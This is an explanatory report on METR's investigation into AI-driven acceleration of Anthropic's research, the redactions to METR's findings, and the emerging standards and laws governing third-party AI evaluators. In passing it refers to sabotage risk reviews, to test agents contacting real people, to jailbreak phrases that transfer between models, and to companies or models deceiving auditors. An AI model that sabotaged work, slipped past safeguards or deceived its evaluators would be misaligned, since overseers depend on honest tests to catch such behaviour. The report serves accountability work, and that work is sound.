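On 12 August 2026, two weeks before it published its account of the Hugging Face attack, METR began a much longer investigation at Anthropic to find out how much Anthropic's models were speeding up the company's research. On 5 November it reported that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as it had before October 2025, and that AI was probably the main reason. In the public version of the report, Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outsiders can check only part of the argument.

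### The threshold and Anthropic's August claim

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out the safeguards it needs as its models improve, includes a threshold for AI-assisted research. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) describes it as the point where such research doubles the pace at which AI capabilities improve, or, as Luisa Rodriguez puts it in a script for the 80,000 Hours podcast, two years of progress in one. By then, Anthropic plans to have made its models much harder to steal and to be monitoring everything that happens in its AI development. If each model helps build the next, people have less and less time to check that a model is safe before it starts work on its successor.

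Anthropic addressed the threshold in a 186-page risk report on 14 August. According to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns as Claude Models Show Early Signs* (2026), the company wrote that AI had made its research significantly faster, but that it did not believe the work was going twice as fast. It kept its rating of the risk from automated research at "low". ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) says Anthropic seemed less sure of that rating than before, since models had reached the top of its best task-based tests. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic details unreleased Model 2, new alignment concerns* (2026) reports that Anthropic also revealed it had an unreleased model more capable than Claude Mythos 5.

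METR had already criticised an earlier version of this argument in May, when it found that the section on automated research in Anthropic's February risk report did not adequately support its conclusion (METR, 2026). Anthropic had relied on a staff survey with too few respondents and overly coarse questions. It had also overlooked the possibility that AI could greatly accelerate research long before it could do all the research itself, which is roughly what METR reported six months later.

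METR published a second report on 5 November, on the August claim itself. After reading both the public risk report and a private version, it concluded that the public one "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring", according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*. Anthropic had written that progress had sped up "by less than a factor of 2". METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from Anthropic's private numbers, Rodriguez reports. Anthropic's statement was therefore correct by only 0.03, far less than the uncertainty in any such estimate, and would have misled readers who took it to mean that the speedup was well below 2.

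### Eleven weeks inside the company

METR's staff worked at Anthropic until 29 October. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, a long commentary by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, quotes METR's summary of what it could see. METR saw benchmark scores for unreleased models, with sample tasks and answers, and figures on training compute (the computing power used to train models) and on how efficient the training methods had become. It also saw staff numbers, counts of merged code, spending on AI agents, internal surveys, and documents on research that agents had done by themselves. It interviewed about 15 key staff on topics agreed beforehand, which excluded the most sensitive ones. In a few cases, Anthropic judged relevant information too sensitive to provide.

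The three most important unreleased models were those METR calls Model 2, Model 3 and Model 4. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, Anthropic finished training them in July, August to September, and September to October, respectively. METR was therefore measuring some of them within weeks of completion.

Two Anthropic researchers, who METR believes know the most about this subject at the company, collected data, did some of the analysis and gave feedback. METR could hardly have understood the material without their help, but this meant that the company under study played a large part in preparing the evidence. In the Hugging Face case, METR had been able to check how complete OpenAI's transcripts were. An outsider can't easily do the same with a table of compute figures, because omissions don't show in the table.

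### What the benchmark scores show

The part of the argument that rests most directly on measurement uses the AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines a model's results on many benchmarks into one score. METR compared how fast the scores of Anthropic's models rose before and after October 2025:

speed-up = points gained per year since October 2025 / points gained per year before

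METR's result was 1.9, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8. Anthropic had published a figure of 1.7 in the system card for its Haiku 5.5 model. METR's figure is higher because it includes newer models that Anthropic hasn't released, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026).

METR repeated the calculation with other statistical methods and other benchmarks, and with some models left out. Nearly every version gave a roughly twofold speed-up. But METR was re-analyzing the same scores each time, so a fault in Anthropic's tests or scoring would affect every result.

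The philosopher Toby Ord accepts the scores but reads them differently. Claude Mythos came from a much larger training run than its predecessors, and a larger run usually brings a one-off jump in ability. Allowing for the jump, he gets a speed-up of about 1.4. METR itself acknowledges another possible distortion, that Anthropic's progress between 2023 and 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make any later pace look fast. Some invented numbers show how much these two readings matter:

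| Reading of the scores | Points per year before | Points in the year after | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Taken at face value | 10 | 19 | 1.9 |
| 5 of the later points came from one large training run | 10 | 14 | 1.4 |
| The early pace was unusually low, and 12 was normal | 12 | 19 | 1.6 |
| Both | 12 | 14 | 1.2 |

Later models can help to tell a jump from a lasting change of pace, because after a jump, scores should go back to rising at the old rate. Zvi concedes that the public models alone fit a single jump at Mythos, but argues that the unreleased models rule it out because their scores kept climbing steeply. That is a good answer to Ord if the scores of Models 2 to 4 are right, but nobody outside Anthropic and METR has been able to reproduce them.

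Buck Shlegeris, an AI safety researcher, gave Ord a different reply. He said the benchmark scores were not METR's main reason for its conclusion, only the part that Anthropic had left in the report. METR does say that the redacted evidence made it take the doubling more seriously. But readers can't assess that evidence, and Ord's objection to the public part still stands.

Anthropic's speed-up also looks smaller when its models are compared with other companies' models instead of its own earlier ones. METR suggests that Anthropic may have been catching up, or that it had tuned its models less closely to the tests than its rivals had. Rodriguez reports that the economist Karthik Tadepalli tried to check the result with public data, expecting to cast doubt on it, but ended up convinced. This is the closest thing to an independent check so far, though Tadepalli could not include the unreleased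 models.

Even a correct score covers only tasks with answers that are easy to grade. METR limits its conclusion to "well-specified tasks" for this reason, and its capability update two weeks later found models much weaker at work that needs judgement. Naam's figures for real work at OpenAI also grew more slowly than benchmark trends would predict. Scores could also understate progress. METR points out that mathematics scores are not rising much faster than before, although models have begun to solve problems that mathematicians had failed to solve for decades.

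### What staff reported

In informal Slack polls in October, Anthropic's employees estimated that the company's most capable internal model made them about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI, double what they had reported for Mythos 5 a few months earlier. METR treated the polls as very weak evidence because people had answered with little effort and because speeding up individual employees doesn't speed up the whole company by the same factor.

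For example, suppose AI makes staff 12 times faster at 55% of their work and doesn't help with the rest. A project that used to take 100 hours now takes about 50: 45 for the unaided part and just under five for the part with AI. Staff could honestly report a twelvefold gain on the tasks they hand to Claude while the company moves only about twice as fast. The polls are therefore consistent with METR's estimate, but they would fit many others equally well.

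Self-reported gains elsewhere are much lower. METR's *Featured Research* describes a survey of 349 technical workers in early 2026, whose median estimate was that AI had raised the value of their work by a factor of 1.4 to 2. METR doubted that even these gains were as large as respondents thought.

Counts of code avoid the problem of self-reporting but have other problems. In July, Kwa (2026) started from Anthropic's statement that its contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021 to 2024. He calculated that if a line of code was still worth as much as before, coding agents alone had more than doubled a researcher's output. Some of his METR colleagues disagree. Claude had checked his mathematics but no other person had, even though he was estimating how useful Claude is.

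The researchers METR interviewed described AI as an assistant that lets them try many more ideas, and most said it had sped up their own area a lot. They also reported early signs that Claude could do larger pieces of research alone. These accounts help explain how AI could double the pace, but about 15 interviews at one company can't establish that it did.

### From a faster pace to its cause

METR's overall estimate is that Anthropic was improving its models at about twice the old rate as of October 2026. This is a judgement informed by the measured figure of 1.9, which is an average for the period since October 2025, whereas the estimate is for the pace at the end of that period. METR would not be surprised if the true value were 1.3 or 3. That range is wider than the confidence interval, which covers only the statistical noise in the scores.

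METR says that most of the staff who worked on the project now hold this view, though considerable uncertainty and disagreement remain (the statement appears in uncutnews' *Die Entwicklung der KI schreitet immer schneller voran*, which carries part of METR's report in German). The staff had initially thought a marked acceleration would be surprising, because research tends to yield diminishing returns and depends heavily on growth in compute. The finding went against what METR expected, which counts somewhat in its favour.

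METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. Hiring, new data or a research breakthrough could have started it, but METR doubts that they explain why it lasted. The timing also fits AI as the cause, since scores began to rise faster at about the time Claude became able to write code by itself for hours, but timing alone is weak evidence. METR believes that other causes probably played a large part in late 2025, but its best guess is that AI now accounts for about 80% of the acceleration.

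METR also looked for anything that might soon slow progress, such as a shortage of data, computing power or new ideas. It found no serious obstacle for the next 12 months, but it changed its view several times as new information arrived, and it isn't confident in this conclusion.

| Claim | METR's figure | Main basis | What outsiders can check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scores have risen faster since October 2025 | 1.9 times (1.5–2.8) | Measurement | Scores of public models |
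| Training compute did not cause it | None given | Anthropic's internal data | Very little |
| Staff work faster with AI | About 12 times | Staff reports | Only surveys of other people |
| The current pace is faster | About 2 times (1.3–3) | Judgement | The scores behind part of it |
| AI is the main cause | About 80% | Judgement | Very little |
| No serious obstacle for a year | None given | Judgement | Very little |

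The measured claim is the best supported, but the claims lower in the table matter more for forecasts. If AI causes most of the speed-up, better AI should speed research up further, whereas the effect of a temporary cause, such as a hiring spree, would fade. Some well-known forecasters changed their views substantially because of the report, so their forecasts now depend partly on evidence that few people have read. Ryan Greenblatt had expected AI to speed progress up by only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year, and said he had been seriously wrong. Shlegeris put the chance that a company builds superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) within a year at about one in three.

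### Whether Anthropic has crossed the threshold

Ajeya Cotra, a METR researcher who was not describing her own investigation, read her colleagues' report alongside Anthropic's policy and thought that the company appeared to have crossed the threshold already. The answer depends on what has to double. If all progress counts, METR's central estimate of two is exactly at the line. If AI has to bring about the doubling, as Zinner and Rodriguez both describe the threshold, only AI's share of the speed-up should count. Treating that share as a simple proportion of the increase gives:

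speed-up due to AI = 1 + share × (total speed-up − 1)

If AI accounts for 80% of the increase in speed and the total speed-up is twofold, AI alone would give a speed-up of 1.8. At the ends of METR's range, it would give about 1.2 and 2.6. The total would have to reach 2.25 for AI alone to account for a doubling. METR's figures are therefore consistent with Anthropic being slightly below, well below or clearly above the threshold.

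Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public and had warned investors in a prospectus that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. On 10 November it filed an amendment stating that it had now met the threshold, "based on what we expect from future models" and on its overall rate of progress, rather than on what it had observed in current models. A day earlier, in the system card for Claude Mythos 5.2, it had judged that this model did not meet the threshold, but called the assessment uncertain. Zinner points out that both statements can be true, because the system card statement concerns a single model and the amendment concerns the direction of the research.

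The amendment came five days after METR's report, and Anthropic has not said whether the report influenced it. Because the amendment is based on future models, it isn't an admission that the August claim was wrong. On 30 November Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company had delayed training its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026) also reports a new rule that, for 14 days, no new model that advances the frontier may be used for research on future models, except for safety work.

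### What Anthropic could remove

METR gave Anthropic a full report of about 100 pages. Anthropic could remove any non-public information before publication. In return, METR could tell readers whether Anthropic had removed anything and whether important findings depended on the removed material. METR was also free to publish its overall conclusions about risk. These terms protected METR's conclusions better than OpenAI's terms for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max had.

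The evidence had much less protection from redaction. Anthropic removed more than half of the evidence METR had found most informative, including its analysis of possible obstacles to further progress. METR provides a table of the main pieces of evidence that shows which ones it could discuss. The table is limited because METR could not describe some redactions clearly without revealing what Anthropic had told it to remove.

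METR says the public must rely on its judgement far more than is ideal, both because some of the evidence is hidden and because that evidence was hard to interpret. Much of it had several plausible interpretations, and researchers at both METR and Anthropic were unsure how to combine it into one picture. Readers therefore have to trust METR's interpretation, whereas if the hidden evidence were a single decisive measurement, they would only need to trust that METR had copied it correctly.

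Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic who leads much of its safety work, replied on the day of publication in a post reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He agreed with many of METR's conclusions and thought it hard to say exactly how much AI was speeding up the research. He accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check. But he wrote that the details of the speed-up's causes are commercially sensitive, and that publishing them could give others "a roadmap" for going faster, which would worsen the risks METR was worried about. He promised that Anthropic would publish its own analysis in the coming weeks, and described the project as separate from its pledge to admit embedded evaluators.

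The roadmap argument is serious. If a particular way of using agents has doubled the pace of research, a full explanation would help rivals copy it. But the argument may not cover everything Anthropic removed, and only people who have read the full report could judge that. Outsiders also can't tell whether Anthropic made a given deletion for commercial or safety reasons.

It's hard to guess which result would have served Anthropic better. Evidence of rapid progress might please investors before a share sale, but it might also alarm regulators and commit the company to expensive safeguards. Anthropic allowed METR to publish that the August report had understated the acceleration, even though it had an obvious reason to suppress that finding.

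### METR's earlier reviews of Anthropic

Anthropic and METR had worked out some of this arrangement a year before. In October 2025, METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) examined Anthropic's argument that its Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 models posed a very low but not negligible risk of sabotage. Sabotage here means harmful actions that a model takes on its own and that contribute to a later catastrophe. Anthropic gave METR both the redacted and unredacted drafts of its report, so METR could compare what the public would read with the full text.

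In that review, METR assessed an argument that Anthropic had already made. Readers had Anthropic's report, with some passages missing, and METR's comments on it, so they could follow the reasoning and disagree with either party. In 2026 METR made its own estimate from Anthropic's internal data. This kind of work is more valuable because it doesn't depend on the company's choice of argument, but readers have less to examine when the company removes the data. METR acknowledged in 2025 that its methods would not hold up against a developer that tried to game the review, and the 2026 project depended even more on Anthropic's good faith.

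In March 2026, METR took another approach to a document that the public can see only in part. METR (2026) assessed the sabotage report for Claude Opus 4.6 as Anthropic had published it on 11 February, then assessed a revised text it received on 3 March. It published both reviews, with an appendix on the differences, and promised to publish another if the final public version changed in ways that affected its opinion. Readers could therefore see how Anthropic's changes affected METR's assessment. They have no such comparison for the November report, because the full version is private.

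METR has also worked under terms other than Anthropic's from November. For its May 2026 Frontier Risk Report, it tested internal models at four companies, including Anthropic, and gave each a private report. METR needed the companies' approval to disclose non-public evidence, but they had no editorial control over the public report, according to Backlist's *METR’s first Frontier Risk Report*.

### What a second check would need

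There is no public sign that another evaluator or a government institute has seen the full report or the data behind it. McCandlish's roadmap argument concerns publication, so it doesn't rule out such a check. A second group could read the evidence under the same confidentiality as METR and publish only its own estimate.

The simplest check would be a re-analysis. To test Ord's explanation, the second group would need every model's score on every benchmark, along with its training date and training compute. Re-running the benchmarks could also catch faults in the scores. UK AISI could run a few of them on Models 2, 3 and 4, read the transcripts for cheating, and add tasks of its own that Anthropic has never seen.

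Neither would test the 80% estimate, which depends on how people weigh interviews, records and internal analyses. To test it, the second group would need the evidence behind the 100-page report and permission to question the same staff. It should also write down its own estimate before reading METR's, because people who know the first answer tend to stay close to it. A large difference between the two would show how much the estimate depends on judgement.

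Finding a suitable group is harder. UK AISI has the technical staff but helps fund METR, and CAISI has published no assessments since June. The journalist Kelsey Piper has suggested that Congress subpoena the full report, and Zvi supports the idea. A subpoena would not require Anthropic's consent, but members of Congress would still need experts to interpret evidence that METR and Anthropic's researchers found ambiguous.

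If Anthropic released the three models, outsiders could check part of the finding without any of this, by testing whether the models' scores lie on the steeper line that METR drew. But on 30 November Anthropic paused the general release of new frontier models until it is better at detecting misuse, so that check may have to wait.

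## Standards and laws for evaluators, and what they say about errors

METR's agreement with Anthropic allowed it to tell readers that Anthropic's August report understated the acceleration. Under different terms, that conclusion might have stayed private. Since 2025, evaluators, researchers and lawmakers have drawn up rules that would leave less to private agreements like this one. Most concern the evaluator's independence from the company it studies, and few cover what should happen after an evaluator publishes a wrong figure.

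The AI Evaluator Forum, an association of independent evaluators, has written a standard for evaluators. AVERI, a non-profit that campaigns for outside audits of AI companies, has proposed a more demanding system. Researchers led by Shayne Longpre have proposed a way to report flaws in AI systems. The EU has a code of practice, California has two new laws and Illinois has one. AI companies also made promises in September 2026. The table compares all of these on independence, publication, correction and notification.

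| Instrument | Must the evaluator be independent? | May it publish without the company's consent? | Must it correct errors in public? | Must it tell a regulator or other evaluators? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Evaluator Forum standard | Yes, to a minimum level | Sets minimum transparency | Not one of its three subjects | Not one of its three subjects |
| AVERI's proposals | Yes | Confidential details stay private | No duty yet; the highest level checks continuously | No duty yet |
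| Longpre and colleagues' proposal | No, anyone can report a flaw | Yes, after a coordinated delay | Covers flaws in AI systems, not evaluators' figures | Yes, through a coordination centre |
| EU code of practice | Yes, with exceptions | Yes for some tests of released models, after a delay | No; the company updates its own report | The company tells the EU's AI Office |
| California SB 813 | Yes | No rule | No | Yearly report on methods and funding |
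| California AB 1405 | Yes | No rule; the report goes to the company | No | Registration details only |
| Illinois SB 315 | Yes | Requires a redacted public report | New audit every year | Copies go to the state |
| Embedded-evaluator pledges | Outside evaluators | Depends on the agreement | No legal duty | No legal duty |
| White House accord | External auditor | No legal right | No legal duty | No legal duty |

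If California's laws had applied to METR in March 2026, its one-line log entry about the regularization mistake would have broken neither of them.

### A minimum standard and a more demanding one

The AI Evaluator Forum's standard, AEF-1, sets minimum conditions for independence, access and transparency in third-party evaluations. It is voluntary, so it works only if evaluators refuse jobs that don't meet it. When an evaluator refuses, the company may give its access to a rival with lower standards. A shared minimum makes refusal easier, because a company that dislikes one evaluator's terms will get the same terms from the next.

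The AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI) wants outsiders to audit whole organizations as well as their models. Miles Brundage, who used to lead policy research at OpenAI, launched it in January 2026 (Fortune, 2026). Rozenshtein and Brundage (2026) discussed the case for these audits in a conversation published by Lawfare. A model can pass every test even if the company stores it insecurely or uses a stronger, untested model for its own research.

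*Frontier AI Auditing*, a paper led by AVERI, proposes audits that cover a company's internal use of AI, its information security and how it makes safety decisions. Auditors would get deep access to non-public information and check the company's claims against it. METR and Redwood Research did not have such a broad scope at OpenAI, where the agreed questions left out the alerts that staff had dismissed.

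The paper describes four AI Assurance Levels, from AAL-1 to AAL-4. A reader could use the level to judge how much confidence an audit deserves, much as a confidence interval shows how precise a figure is. AAL-1 is an audit of limited duration, which the paper recommends as the baseline for all frontier AI. AAL-4 involves continuous checks that should work even if the company tries to deceive the auditor. Brundage calls such deception the "Volkswagen problem", after the carmaker whose software detected emissions tests and reduced pollution only during them.

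Continuous checks would also help catch honest mistakes. An auditor who stays can compare this month's records with last month's and find gaps that an auditor who leaves after six days might miss. But even a thorough auditor can make a mistake in a formula, and the levels only measure how thoroughly the auditor checks the company. They don't provide for a second auditor to check the first.

The Decoder reports that AVERI raised $7.5 million, partly from employees of AI companies, who Brundage says want more accountability. These donations raise a question about AVERI's own independence. METR refuses donations from employees of the leading companies. Such donations matter less at AVERI as long as it proposes standards and doesn't itself judge the donors' employers.

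### Reporting a flaw to everyone it affects

Software companies have long had procedures for outsiders who find security holes. Longpre, Klyman and colleagues (2025), in *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough*, proposed extending them to AI. Their definition of a flaw is broad and covers safety problems and other undesirable effects as well as security holes. The process would work roughly as follows:

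1. Someone finds a flaw and fills in a standard report. It identifies the system and version, describes what happened and how to reproduce it, and names the policy that the behaviour violates.
2. The finder follows published rules of engagement, such as leaving other users' data alone. In return, the company promises not to sue or to close the finder's account, a protection known as a safe harbour.
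3. The finder sends the report to the company's disclosure programme, which accepts all kinds of flaws and may pay a reward.
4. A coordination centre passes the report to other organizations that the flaw may affect, including rival developers and companies that build products on the model.
5. The recipients get time to fix the flaw before the details become public.

The fourth step distinguishes this proposal from an ordinary complaints address. A phrase that gets past one model's safeguards often works on other companies' models too. Without a centre, whoever finds such a phrase has to guess which companies are affected and contact each one, and may face different legal terms from each.

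Stanford HAI's *Strengthening AI Accountability Through Better Third Party Evaluations*, an account of a workshop, also calls for safe harbours and better coordination. In the workshop's keynote, Rumman Chowdhury, who heads the evaluation non-profit Humane Intelligence, criticised a system in which "companies write their own tests and they grade themselves". Outside evaluators also write and grade their own tests, so the criticism applies to them unless someone else can check their work.

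The proposal is meant for flaws in AI systems, but the same process could be used to report faulty evaluations. Suppose a researcher finds that a new version of Inspect, the software that UK AISI and METR both use, cuts off answers above a certain length and marks them wrong. The researcher would report the version number, an example and the kinds of task affected. The coordination centre would send the report to every known user of that version. Each evaluator would search its logs for affected answers, rescore them and publish the old and new figures.

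At present, the researcher could report the bug on Inspect's public issue tracker. That would probably get the software fixed, but evaluators who had already published scores might not notice, or might not check whether their scores had changed. A good report would therefore have one part for the software's maintainers and another for the people who have relied on its results.

A centre of this kind needs members who trust it with unpublished problems. Allied government institutes already have agreements to exchange methods and results, but non-profits and independent researchers are mostly not part of them. Including these groups in the centre would get the information to more of the people who need it, though governments would probably share less with the centre.

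### The European code

The EU published its *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI* in July 2025. Companies can sign it to help show that they comply with the AI Act, the EU's main AI law. The code's safety and security chapter applies to the most capable models and requires signatories to have independent external evaluators test them, in addition to their own tests. A company can skip the outside test if the model is similar to one already shown to be safe, or if the company searched early enough and found nobody qualified.

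To qualify, evaluators need expertise in the risk they are testing, adequate security and a commitment to protect confidential information. The company must give them enough access, information and time, but the code describes what is appropriate only in general terms. A company and an evaluator could disagree about whether this includes the model's chain of thought or a version without safeguards. More access makes both kinds of error less likely, because the evaluator is better able to find a dangerous ability that a brief test would miss and to notice when an apparent ability came from a fault in the test.

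The code comes closest to giving evaluators a right to publish in its rules for models already on the market. Signatories must give some independent evaluators free access to these models and must not retaliate against them for publishing their findings. The evaluators must act responsibly and follow the company's disclosure timetable, which normally can't delay publication by more than 30 business days. A longer delay is possible if publication would make a serious risk worse.

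The code relies on the company for corrections. Each signatory gives the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises these models, a report explaining why it considers the model's risks acceptable. If new information undermines that explanation, the company must update the report and include a changelog. The regulator could learn of an evaluator's mistake this way, but only if the company knew about the mistake and thought it serious enough to require an update. The public might see a summary of the report or might not see any of it.

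The AI Act's duties for general-purpose models have applied since August 2025, and the Act gave the Commission powers to enforce them from 2 August 2026. Companies don't have to sign the code, and Meta refused to when it came out. A company that doesn't sign still has to comply with the Act, but can propose another way of doing so.

### California's two laws

Governor Gavin Newsom approved SB 813 on 9 September 2026, according to LegiScan's *CA SB813* (2026). The law creates an official status for evaluators, the "independent verification organization". *Newsom Signs McNerney's Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks*, from Sen. Jerry McNerney's office, calls the law the first of its kind in the country and says it takes effect on 1 January. However, developers don't have to hire such an organization or undergo any audit.

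The law's most important date is a year later, 1 January 2028. The enacted text, reproduced in CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026), sets that date as the deadline for writing the application requirements, the selection criteria and the procedures for suspending an organization. It doesn't require the state's Government Operations Agency to approve anyone by then, although *California is deciding who may verify AI*, an article about the bill, reported that the state must certify these organizations by that date. An approved organization submits its first yearly report no sooner than 12 months after approval, so the first reports may not arrive until 2029.

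The independence criteria allow an organization to take payment at market rates from the company it assesses, but neither the payment nor its amount can depend on the result. The organization must also be free of the company's control when it reaches its conclusions. These rules would stop a company from paying a bonus for a favourable verdict, but it could still hire a more lenient evaluator the following year, and that possibility may influence an evaluator just as much.

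Free access to models is harder to classify than a fee. METR's investigation of the Hugging Face attack used about $400,000 worth of API credits, which OpenAI supplied free, according to *California is deciding who may verify AI*. METR spent the credits on examining the evidence and kept none as income, so they gave it little reason to favour OpenAI. But METR could not have read as much material without a gift from the company it was investigating. An evaluator with its own computing budget would have been in a stronger position.

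The yearly report must summarize the organization's methods and disclose changes in its funding and governance. It doesn't have to list the organization's findings or any mistakes in earlier findings. The agency can suspend an organization for material misrepresentations in its audit reports, or for conduct that casts doubt on its competence. An honest error is not a misrepresentation, and the law doesn't reward organizations for admitting errors promptly.

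SB 813 is more useful on redactions. An organization that removes information from its yearly report must describe what kind of information it removed and why, as far as it safely can, and keep the full version for five years. METR had a similar right under its agreement with Anthropic, but a legal duty would not depend on the company's goodwill. However, California's rule covers only the organization's own yearly report, not a report on a company's models.

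Earlier drafts of the law would have given companies a much stronger reason to volunteer. In the first draft, a developer whose certified model caused harm could have used the certificate as a defence in court. A later draft instead presumed that the developer had taken reasonable care unless the injured person proved otherwise. In the final law, an audit is only relevant evidence. This change also limits the damage from a wrong assessment, because under the first draft someone harmed by a model could have lost in court over a certificate based on a faulty test.

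The companion law, AB 1405, covers AI auditors more generally. From 1 January 2029, auditors must register with the state before they can carry out a "covered AI audit", according to the enacted text reproduced in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026). A covered audit assesses the internal controls, processes or systems that a company needs to comply with state law. This would probably include checking whether a developer follows its published safety framework. METR could continue to publish its time-horizon chart without registering, because estimating a model's time horizon would not be a covered audit.

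Registered auditors can't audit their own work. For example, a firm that built a company's test environment couldn't certify that environment as secure. Auditors also can't assign someone to audit a subject that the person was responsible for at the same company within the past 12 months, and individuals can't seek a job with a company while they are auditing it. An earlier draft of the law would have banned them from joining the company for a year after the audit. The final law allows them to start negotiating a job as soon as the audit ends.

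The audit report must explain its limitations, including any gaps in the evidence or access the auditor had. Such a statement would have made several of the disputed figures in earlier cases easier to interpret. But the auditor has to give the report only to the company. The law doesn't require the auditor to publish it or allow the company to veto publication, so publication depends on their contract. A 2025 draft would have limited disclosure without the company's written authorization, according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *AB 1405* (2025), but the final text doesn't contain that restriction.

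An auditor has 90 days to tell the state about changes that make its public registration details inaccurate, but no similar deadline applies to a mistake in an audit. The auditor must keep its reports and supporting documents for ten years, so an investigator could later work out what went wrong. Members of the public can report misconduct, and auditors may not punish employees who do so.

### Annual audits in Illinois

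Illinois went further than California by making audits compulsory. Governor JB Pritzker signed SB 315, the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, in early July 2026. The law firm Latham & Watkins says it is the first US law to require large developers of frontier AI to undergo annual independent audits. The requirement applies to developers with yearly revenue above $500 million.

Parts of the Illinois law, including whistleblower protections, take effect on 1 January 2027, but the audits begin a year later, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). The firm thinks the similar laws in California, New York and Illinois have in effect created a national standard, because developers operate in all three states. An audit that Illinois requires could therefore influence how a company behaves everywhere.

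According to *Illinois SB 315*, a summary by Carahsoft, a company that sells technology to governments, the auditor must be financially independent of the developer. A redacted version of the audit report must be published within 30 days, and copies go to a state agency and the attorney general. The developer therefore can't keep an unwelcome audit secret, as it could under AB 1405.

These audits check compliance. The Illinois General Assembly's *Public Act 104-0538* defines a frontier AI framework as a developer's documented protocols for assessing, managing and reducing catastrophic risks. An auditor can confirm that a developer ran the tests described in its framework without confirming that the tests were any good. If the framework relies on a benchmark with errors in its answer key, the developer can follow every step and still get a misleading score.

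The law also requires companies to report critical safety incidents to state regulators. An agent breaking into another company's network might qualify, but a wrong score normally wouldn't, even if the company had relied on it to decide what safeguards its model needed. Most of the faults in earlier cases wouldn't qualify, because nobody was harmed at the time and it took months to find out whether the faults mattered.

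One of the law's definitions may help outside evaluators. Giving a model to a third party mainly for research or evaluation does not count as "deploying" it, so a company can share an unreleased model with METR without taking on the duties that come with deployment. Without that exception, companies would have had a reason to postpone outside tests until just before deployment.

### Promises made in September 2026

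On 12 September Dario Amodei published an essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*, and committed Anthropic to admitting embedded evaluators, outsiders who work inside a company for longer than a single test. Sam Altman promised that OpenAI would do the same.

More time inside a company helps, as METR's repeat visits to OpenAI showed. But the company may still be able to remove an embedded evaluator's evidence before publication, as Anthropic did with METR's evidence. An evaluator who stays for a year also gets to know the staff and depends on them for data, which makes it harder to write that they were wrong.

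Anthropic's Sam McCandlish described METR's project as separate from the pledge, so the November report doesn't show that Anthropic has carried out the pledge. If the companies want outsiders to trust the arrangement, they should publish its terms, including who chooses the evaluators, who can end the arrangement and who decides what goes into a correction.

On 29 September President Trump and the heads of six technology companies, including Anthropic and OpenAI, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. According to the Associated Press, it provides for internal controls, an external auditor and a committee of the company's board. Trump called it morally binding, but no court can enforce it, and it offers no remedy to someone who finds an error in an audit. It could still make outside audits more normal among companies that had resisted them.

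Brundage expects that insurers and large business customers could start to demand audits of AI companies even without a law, The Decoder reports. An insurer that set its prices using a faulty capability figure would want to hear about the correction quickly, and could write a contract that requires the company to report corrections promptly. The public would benefit only if the contract also required the company to publish them.

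### The dispute over mandatory disclosure

A legal duty to disclose errors would help most where one evaluator's mistake is likely to affect another. If the law had required Anthropic in July to warn everyone testing Mythos 5, UK AISI might have stopped its runs before its agents contacted real people. The case for prompt notice is weaker for a statistical error that changes a figure by two per cent.

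Because some details are dangerous to publish, the Canadian government's AI Safety Institute argues for "selective disclosure", with as much openness as possible. According to the AI Security Institute, evaluators would explain their aims and methods but withhold material such as biological and cyber datasets or successful attacks on safeguards. The Canadian institute's *What information should AI evaluators share?* adds that readers need to know whether a test represents a typical user or a skilled attacker. A correction needs the same context, since an error that hardly affects the first kind of test could overturn the result of the second.

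Most corrections can be published with few dangerous details. An evaluator could announce that four of 50 biology questions had wrong answers and that a model's score had risen from 60% to 66%, without revealing any of the questions. Occasionally, even the new score might be sensitive, for example if it showed that a public model could carry out a serious attack. The evaluator could tell other evaluators and the regulator in confidence before publishing the correction. Such dangers justify delaying or shortening some notices, but are a poor reason to have no duty to report errors.

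The effect on access is harder to predict. The Frontier Model Forum, an association of AI companies, supports third-party assessments "where appropriate", to confirm a company's claims, add an independent method or bring in missing expertise. That wording lets companies decide when an assessment is appropriate. If working with METR meant that every later mistake became public, a cautious company might choose a more discreet evaluator or none. METR has acknowledged that concern about future access affected some of its drafting.

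Corrections don't always hurt companies, though. The repair of FrontierMath, for example, raised every model's score. And a company can't refuse an audit because it dislikes the terms if the law requires one. Illinois has made compliance audits mandatory, but capability tests by outsiders remain voluntary there. A strict duty to disclose errors in those tests would be safer if lawmakers also guaranteed testers access to the models.

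The rule could also push evaluators towards easy tests. Suppose a state agency counts corrections when it decides whom to approve:

| Invented evaluator | Results published | Later corrected | Share corrected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multiple-choice tests, public data | 100 | 2 | 2% |
| Week-long agent tasks, public data | 20 | 4 | 20% |
| Week-long agent tasks, no public data | 20 | 0 | 0% |

The second evaluator looks ten times worse than the first, although it attempted something much harder and perhaps more useful. The third looks perfect because nobody can check its work. An evaluator that wanted approval would learn to avoid long tasks or keep its data private. METR would probably be the first to lose out under a crude count, because outsiders can check more of its work.

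An agency could avoid this by judging how evaluators handle errors instead of how many they admit. It could ask when the evaluator learned of the mistake, how long it took to warn users, and whether it published the old and new figures together. The agency could adopt such a rule under SB 813, which gives it until 2028 to write its criteria and requires it to consult evaluators. It could also promise not to suspend organizations for honest mistakes they report promptly, much as Longpre and colleagues propose to protect people who report flaws in AI systems.

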